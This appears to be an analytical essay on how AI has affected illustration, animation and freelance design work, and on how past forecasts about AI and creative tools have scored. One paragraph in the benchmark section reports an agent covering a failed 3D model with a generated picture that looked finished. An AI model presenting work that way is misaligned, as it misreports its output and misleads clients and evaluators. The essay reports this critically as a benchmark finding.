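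Even the mildest version of Katzenberg's prediction has failed. The major studios' animated films still credit hundreds of artists, as Disney's *Zootopia 2* did in November 2025. In September 2025, the makers of *Critterz*, an animated feature that OpenAI supported with its tools and computing power, announced that they planned to finish it in about nine months instead of three years. They had good reason to be optimistic, yet their plan would have saved 75% of the time, less than Katzenberg's 90%.

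His deadline was also short compared with the time it takes to make a film. A film that takes five years and comes out in November 2026 went into production in 2021, before any of these tools existed. For his prediction to come true, a studio would have had to trust AI with most of a film by about 2025, when the tools were much worse than they are now. The first film made with a tenth of the labour could therefore come out a couple of years after the technology is ready.

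### Predictions that artists were safe

Others predicted that AI would not replace artists, at least for a long time. The actor and director Ben Affleck told a CNBC conference in November 2024 that films would be "one of the last things" that AI replaced, if it replaced everything. But he expected it to take over some laborious and expensive parts of film-making, and he thought visual effects companies were in trouble. So far his forecast looks more accurate than Russo's, but "one of the last" has no date, so it can't be proved wrong for many years.

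US government forecasters were also fairly calm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of both graphic designers and animators will grow slowly from 2024 to 2034. We won't be able to fully check those projections for another eight years.

In a summary of the freelance marketplace Upwork's 2026 skills report, the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources, writes that AI "has not eroded demand for foundational human work". Graphic design was among the skills that clients wanted most, and its rank held steady over the year. However, a ranking can stay the same while the whole market shrinks, as it would if clients hired a fifth fewer designers, programmers and assistants.

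### What a client pays for besides the picture

The main character in a children's book has to have the same face, coat and height on every page. If the publisher asks for a shorter coat, the illustrator has to shorten it in every picture without changing anything else. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026), a paper on prompting Google's image model, describes the problem as a gap between making attractive pictures and making ones that are reliable, precise and consistent across a batch. It draws on about 4,800 images made for real jobs over six months, and reports that more than 95% of first attempts at information graphics using its method had the requested layout and lettering. That is a good result, but it comes from the method's developer and concerns arrangement more than accuracy.

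Clients also want files they can edit. A package designer may need to move the lettering for the French edition, or give a printer the artwork in separate layers, but image models usually produce one flat picture. Professionals therefore combine several tools. *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of AI in creative work, describes a common routine in mid-2026. The artist generates a first image in one program, makes consistent versions of the character in a second, and finishes them in Photoshop, using its AI tools for jobs such as filling gaps and removing objects. Research by Adobe (2026), which sells such tools, finds that creative professionals use AI mainly for early ideas and routine post-production. About 85% of those in the US felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming.

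An illustrator can sell a client the exclusive right to a picture, but in the United States a picture made only from a prompt may have no copyright to sell. The US Copyright Office decided in 2023 that copyright in the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* covered its text and the arrangement of its pages, but not the individual Midjourney images. In January 2025 it concluded that prompts alone don't give the user enough control to count as an author. The lack of copyright hardly matters for a picture in a slide presentation, but it matters a great deal for a mascot that a company wants to keep for 20 years, although trademark law may give some protection.

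### A test with whole commissions

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on complete freelance jobs. They kept 240 projects, drawn from 550 past projects by 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and some work from elsewhere. The projects include 3D models, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each has the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

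An AI agent gets the brief and the files and works without help. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time. Detailed checklists were tried first but dropped, partly because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

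These are the best scores at launch and some later ones, from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with the percentages converted into projects:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

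Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% when it came out, so the figure has since been corrected slightly. If the 240 projects are a random sample of similar work, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20%. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best rate today is likely higher.

Part of the sixfold increase came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had up to $150, 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor where needed, and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. These changes are sensible, since a company would do the same.

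### How the agents did on visual work

The published scores don't include a separate rate for illustration. In the first round, the few successes were mostly creative jobs, including some adverts and logos that matched or beat the human work. The failures included childlike drawings built from simple shapes, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and a house that looked different in each view. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the submissions, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. One submission could have several of these faults.

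The Center for AI Safety shows three visual projects from the 2026 round. In the first, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The second project was a one-minute animated advert for a tree surgeon, set to a recorded voice. The newer models' animation was smoother and fitted the sound better. The third was a redesigned bathroom, shown in pictures and a floor plan with measurements. Evaluators would not have accepted any of Fable 5's three submissions as finished work.

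GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and make the picture from it, but its model was a misshapen, untextured block, and it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Someone who looked only at the picture would have been pleased, even though a builder could not have used the model. An automated judge that the Center built made the same kind of mistake, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.3%.

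The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project had taken a person increased. Models could make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music. This is a reason to doubt predictions about which illustrators' jobs are safe if they are based on how many hours a drawing takes.

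### Why a low score can still cost illustrators work

The automation rate understates some of the threat to illustrators. It counts only work at least as good as a professional's, but a client may accept a worse picture if it costs almost nothing. The test also has the agent work alone, so it leaves out designers who use AI to take on twice as many jobs.

In other ways the benchmark is too generous. The researchers left out jobs that require talking to the client, which removes most revisions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. An illustrator often has to work out what the client wants before there is a usable brief.

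The index includes a measure of how much money the agents could save. If a professional charges $H_i$ for project $i$ and the cheapest AI that does it acceptably costs $A_i$, the saving over all the projects is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i\min(H_i,A_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

If every AI fails on a project, $A_i$ is treated as infinite, so the client pays the professional. For example, if a professional would charge $200 for each of ten hypothetical projects and an AI completes one of them for $50, the total falls from $2,000 to $1,850, a saving of 7.5%.

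This formula works only if the client knows in advance which jobs the AI can do. Otherwise, the client also pays for failed attempts. If an attempt costs $150 and succeeds 15.8% of the time, trying the AI first saves money only when the professional would charge more than $150/0.158, or about $950. The average project in the index costs $633. At $50 per attempt, the threshold falls to about $316. These calculations ignore the time spent checking the result and assume that success doesn't depend on price. A picture from an image model costs only cents, so the model is worth trying even for a $20 job.

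The first round suggests that cheaper jobs are automated first. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Its successful projects were worth about $290 each, less than half the average for all projects.

### What happened on freelance platforms

Freelance job posts are a good place to look for an effect, because a client who no longer needs an illustrator doesn't post the job. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform. They measured how posts for work that AI could do changed after the new tools appeared, and subtracted the change in posts for work that it couldn't. If design posts fell by 25% and the comparison group by 8%, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 17 percentage points.

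After the image models appeared in 2022, job posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT. In another study of an online labour market, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found much smaller effects. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. They found similar effects from image models. Both results can be true because one study counts posts while the other follows individual freelancers, and a post that attracts no suitable offer never becomes a job.

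The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit all freelance work equally, such as the end of the pandemic boom, but not the effect of anything that hit design harder, such as a fall in spending by young companies that need logos. Repeating the study today would require a different comparison group, because the original included video and audio services, which AI can now partly do.

Later evidence covers a longer period but is less specific to pictures. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Siddiq and Zhang at UCLA of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Ratings, education and work history became about 8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If illustration follows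 the same pattern, clients will choose illustrators less for their reputation and more for their low prices.

Figures from the first half of 2026 suggest that AI has hurt beginners most. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% while the whole market fell by 19.1%, a drop of about 13% relative to the market. The article also says Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI had clearly affected contracts of $500 or less, roughly the price range in which the first agents succeeded. But the figures have no comparison group, and a weak economy could also hurt beginners most.

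Some freelancers are gaining. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, although pay per contract fell, by 13% according to the Chinese article. Together, these figures imply that total pay for this work rose by about 65% ($1.90\times0.87=1.65$). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects in general. Both companies benefit if clients believe that AI creates work. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites Guardian figures on jobs fixing AI output, but freelancers told the newspaper that clients offer very little for this work.

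### What illustrators report and what the job figures show

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members about AI, and about 800 replied. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to AI and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income.

These numbers are useful because official statistics barely cover self-employed illustrators. But only a small share of members replied to the survey, and those who had lost work had more reason to. Illustrators also usually can't tell whether a client has stopped calling because it is using an image model or for another reason, such as closing the magazine. The survey is nearly three years old, and today's models are far better.

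Around the same time, the consultancy CVL Economics forecast AI's effect on American entertainment jobs. The Animation Guild, a union, and other artists' groups commissioned the forecast, so CVL had an interest in drawing attention to the danger. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in late 2023, and three-quarters said AI had already helped their division cut or combine jobs. From their answers, CVL estimated that by 2026 AI would affect enough of the tasks in about 204,000 jobs for employers to combine, replace or eliminate those jobs. About 118,500 of them were in film, television and animation, or 21% of the jobs in those industries.

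This forecast closely matches later reported job losses, but mostly by coincidence. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports an analysis in which US creative and media employment fell by 200,000 after ChatGPT's release in 2022. That figure includes losses from before CVL's forecast and covers a different set of industries. CVL also counted jobs that AI would change or merge, not all of which would be lost.

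More importantly, the fall has other causes. Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023. Streaming companies had ordered a huge number of programmes to compete for subscribers, and then cut back. Productions moved to countries with better tax breaks, and newspapers had been losing staff for two decades. A total for the whole sector can't separate the effects of these changes from those of AI. Testing CVL's forecast properly would require comparing studios that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't, or at least comparing jobs such as 3D modelling with jobs on the same films that AI can't do.

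CVL may have been right that AI would disrupt many jobs, but the employment figures don't confirm it. The freelance studies cover a smaller market, but they are better evidence of an effect on illustrators because they have a comparison group.

### Capability or adoption?

| Prediction | Could the tools do it in time? | Did people adopt them for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia: final drafts in about 2025 | Yes for many adverts and logos, no for architecture | Partly, usually with a person finishing the work |
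| Russo: an AI-made film by April 2025 | Only on a lenient reading | Not for mainstream films |
| Katzenberg: a tenth of the labour by November 2026 | Nobody has shown it | No |
| CVL: about 204,000 jobs affected by 2026 | Agents still fail most whole projects | Some, but the number is unknown |

Russo's prediction failed because the tools weren't capable enough. No AI had made a convincing film on request, so studio resistance wasn't the obstacle. Katzenberg's probably failed both because of the tools' limits and because studios are slow to adopt them. The tools still have trouble keeping a design consistent, and a studio can't easily change how it works halfway through a film. Even if the tools had been good enough by 2024, his date would have left studios little time to switch.

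None of these predictions failed only because people were slow to adopt the tools. Sequoia's is the clearest case of slow adoption. Image models could produce a usable final logo by 2025, but professionals still mostly use them for ideas and finishing touches, partly because of copyright and partly because they need editable files.

Demand for small commissions fell before image models could match professional illustrators. Posts for design work declined in 2022 and 2023, when the models were still bad at hands and lettering and no agent could complete a whole project. Those clients evidently didn't need a picture as good as a professional's. A forecaster who expected illustrators to lose work only once AI matched them would have been years late.

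## How have forecasts like these been scored, and what base rate do they give?

People who grade old technology forecasts often find that between a third and a half came true. The record for creative work looks similar. Of the dated predictions from Simon and Newell's to Katzenberg's, ten have a clear result, and five came true. But ten is a small sample, and other reasonable ways of counting give base rates from about a third to more than three-quarters.

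### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had predicted only a somewhat weaker or much stronger AI, he used that date unchanged.

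Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. About a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation is that a date in that range makes the forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong during the forecaster's career.

Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and all 15 predictions had failed. This is weak evidence about the other 80. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so any prediction whose date had passed had to be wrong.

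The paper also reported that experts and non-experts chose very similar dates, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to identify the experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil and at least four other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, people working on general AI had put 54% of theirs 10 to 25 years ahead, while other AI researchers had put 27% of theirs in that range.

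### Futurists and science fiction writers

Kurzweil's books are easier to grade because they contain many predictions whose dates have passed. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Of the marks from nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false.

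For the 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers gave 3,078 marks to 105 statements. Marks on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, most of them about virtual reality, and judged all five false.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports a larger exercise from 2022. The consultancy Arb Research searched about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions and graded them. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

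| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

A prediction counted as difficult if it went beyond the trends of its time or was unusually detailed. Heinlein got only one of 17 such predictions right, and some of his other correct predictions were obvious, such as his claim that there would be no time travel.

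Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so a respectable record for futurists helps his case. But he chose the three writers for their fame as storytellers rather than for accurate forecasts, which makes the sample fairer than most.

He also cites a study that judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. One reader thinks Kahn and Wiener were 90% to 95% confident in their forecasts. If they had given every forecast 90%, their average Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

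### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

More recent forecasters state probabilities, which makes their errors easier to measure. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on world politics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to have a known answer. Both groups had thought the actual progress of AI unlikely:

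| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts.

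The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the educated members of the public who took part, but individually they did no better than two mechanical rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. This gives some support for extrapolating the ratings of image models, but there have been few repeated tests of specialist work from which to draw a trend.

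*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the institute also runs. The panel began in June 2025, so most of its forecasts are still open. One early result again suggests that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median AI expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5.

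According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model's result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, which was nearly all the progress expected for the year, with more than seven months left.

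Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months. He also scored his own forecasts from March 2025, which were too slow.

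Russo and Katzenberg made the opposite mistake with films, but their predictions depended on a finished film or a studio changing how it works, while a benchmark question depends only on one model reaching a score.

### Four faults in the scoring

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people repeat predictions that are bold, and bold predictions fail more often. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions about AI that it calls the loudest. By September, five had a result, and only one of those had come true. But the State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, counts 33 hits among 69 of its own predictions, or 48%.

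Cautious forecasts get less attention. *2025 in AI predictions* credits Marcus with correctly predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Dan Luu, a blogger who graded a range of well-known forecasters, scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, mainly because Caplan bet against other people's rash predictions. A high hit rate may therefore reflect good judgement about which bets to take more than an ability to predict the future.

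Vague wording also makes generous marking more likely. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's graders first marked this correct, apparently because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control of every plane. The person who collected the data agreed to change the mark to "ambiguous", though the reader still thought the prediction was wrong.

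Even judges with the same instructions disagree. A second group of volunteers rated 30% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as more true than false, compared with 42% for the first group. Kurzweil himself had claimed that 102 out of 108, or 94%, were correct. Luu checked a different list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 7% were accurate. Others had claimed 86% for that list.

Some of the disagreement concerns single words. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 computers would be so widespread that a student without one would rarely have a problem. The volunteers' marks had a standard deviation of 1.7 out of a possible 2, so they were split almost evenly between "true" and "false". The volunteers could easily have agreed about how many students had computers but disagreed about what "rarely" meant.

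Scorers also have no agreed value for partial success. The State of AI Report's 48% becomes 57% if its 13 partial hits earn half a point each. Asimov's 44% leaves out 14 ambiguous cases, and would be 35% if they all counted as misses or 56% if they all counted as hits.

Splitting a prediction into parts can have a similar effect. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list counted these as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half credit even though the only interesting part of his prediction had failed.

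### A tally for creative work

To make a base rate for creative tools, I-don't-know cases and all, one has to set a rule for what to count. The rule here is that a prediction needs a date and must concern pictures, films, music or writing, and that its date must have passed unless it has already come true. It is a hit if the predicted thing happened by the date. Sixteen of the predictions from Simon and Newell onwards qualify:

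| Result | Capability forecasts | Adoption forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | Music of aesthetic value by 1967; a win on Alexander's prompts during 2023; an AI-made film by April 2025 | Brainwave music as a popular genre by 2009; animation with a tenth of the labour by November 2026 |
| About right | A convincing imitation of an artist's songs by 2027; a Top 40 song by 2027; a win on Alexander's prompts by June 2025; 30 pictures a second by about 2024 | – |
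| Too late | A history essay with a high grade by 2026 | – |
| Borderline | Final drafts of pictures by about 2025 | Art made with intelligent software, changing wall screens and cybernetic musicians by 2009; virtual artists taken seriously by 2019; 204,000 entertainment jobs affected by 2026 |

Affleck's prediction isn't in the table because it has no date, and Sequoia's for 2030 isn't there because it could still come true.

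With $h$ hits in $n$ cases, a common estimate of the chance that the next similar prediction comes true is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

This is like adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record, so a short run of misses doesn't give a probability of zero. Two misses and no hits, for instance, give a 25% chance of a hit.

The essay came true well before its date, so it counts as a hit along with the four in the "about right" row. There are also five clear misses, so the estimate is $6/12$, or 50%. But it changes a lot with the choice of cases:

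| Cases counted | Hits | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear results only | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| All, with borderline cases as misses | 5 | 16 | 33% |
| All, with borderline cases as hits | 11 | 16 | 67% |
| Clear capability forecasts | 5 | 8 | 60% |
| Clear adoption forecasts | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Clear results on pictures and films | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Clear results whose date has passed | 3 | 8 | 40% |
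| Clear results, plus 15 more that Kurzweil marked correct | 20 | 25 | 78% |

The last row adds the other predictions about the arts in 2009 for which Kurzweil gave himself full marks. His generous marking of a single book raises the base rate from 50% to 78%.

Leaving out the two songs, which aren't due until 2027, lowers the rate to 40%. There is a good argument for excluding them, since a prediction that isn't due yet can count as an early hit but not as a miss. Including such predictions makes forecasters look more accurate than they are.

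The apparently large difference between capability and adoption rests on just two clear adoption forecasts. If the five borderline ones are included, the base rate for adoption could be anywhere from 11% to 67%. Words like "popular" and "affected" make these forecasts especially hard to score.

Ten cases are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. Even if they were independent examples of one kind of forecast, the true rate would probably be between 23% and 77%. They aren't independent, because three of the five hits come from the same survey and two of the ten forecasts concern the same image prompts. The formula also gives 50% with no cases, so the headline figure is the same as the estimate before any data were collected.

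All five misses were too early because a prediction that something will happen by a certain date can only miss in that direction. People who think machines won't manage a task seldom give a date, so their mistakes rarely enter a table like this one. Vitor did agree to a deadline, and expected slower progress than there was, but the bet counts only once here. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament is better evidence of whether forecasters expect progress too early or too late, because participants gave probabilities for outcomes that could turn out above or below their expectations.

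A forecaster could instead use a broader set of cases. Arb's three writers were right in 171 of 389 clear results, or 44%, and the State of AI Report was right 48% of the time, counting partial hits as misses. These samples are much larger, but space travel and AI company news have little to do with whether an illustrator's client will accept a picture. For a new dated prediction about creative tools, between 40% and 50% is a reasonable starting point, mostly because nothing in these records justifies a more extreme one. The details of the prediction should then count for more than the starting point.

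### Forecasts that are still open

On Manifold, Alexander has asked whether an AI will be able to generate a full-length, high-quality film from a prompt in 2028. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, but it needn't be indistinguishable from one. The system doesn't have to be public, as long as people can confirm that it exists, so this question, unlike Katzenberg's, is only about capability. The judge will still have to decide whether the film's quality is high enough.

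The two failed forecasts by Russo and Katzenberg would alone give a base rate of 25%, although today's video tools are far better than those of 2023.

Forecasts on prediction sites deserve some weight on questions like this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. That average is compatible with large errors on single questions, such as the 90% chance that Metaculus gave to a win on Alexander's prompts in 2023.

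The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has an open question on whether, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, which includes illustration, though the question doesn't name it. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

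The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening. If it does happen, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will be by 2039 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Image models could match botanical illustrators long before then, because the definition requires AI to match every office profession.

Marcus's offer to bet on hard prompts, which runs to the end of 2027, is closer to specialist illustration than the film question is. But the two sides would first have to agree on who writes the prompts and how many failures would settle the bet.

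Sequoia's forecast for 2030 also can't be scored yet, and neither can the US projections for designers' and animators' jobs up to 2034. Those projections can eventually be checked against the government's own employment figures.
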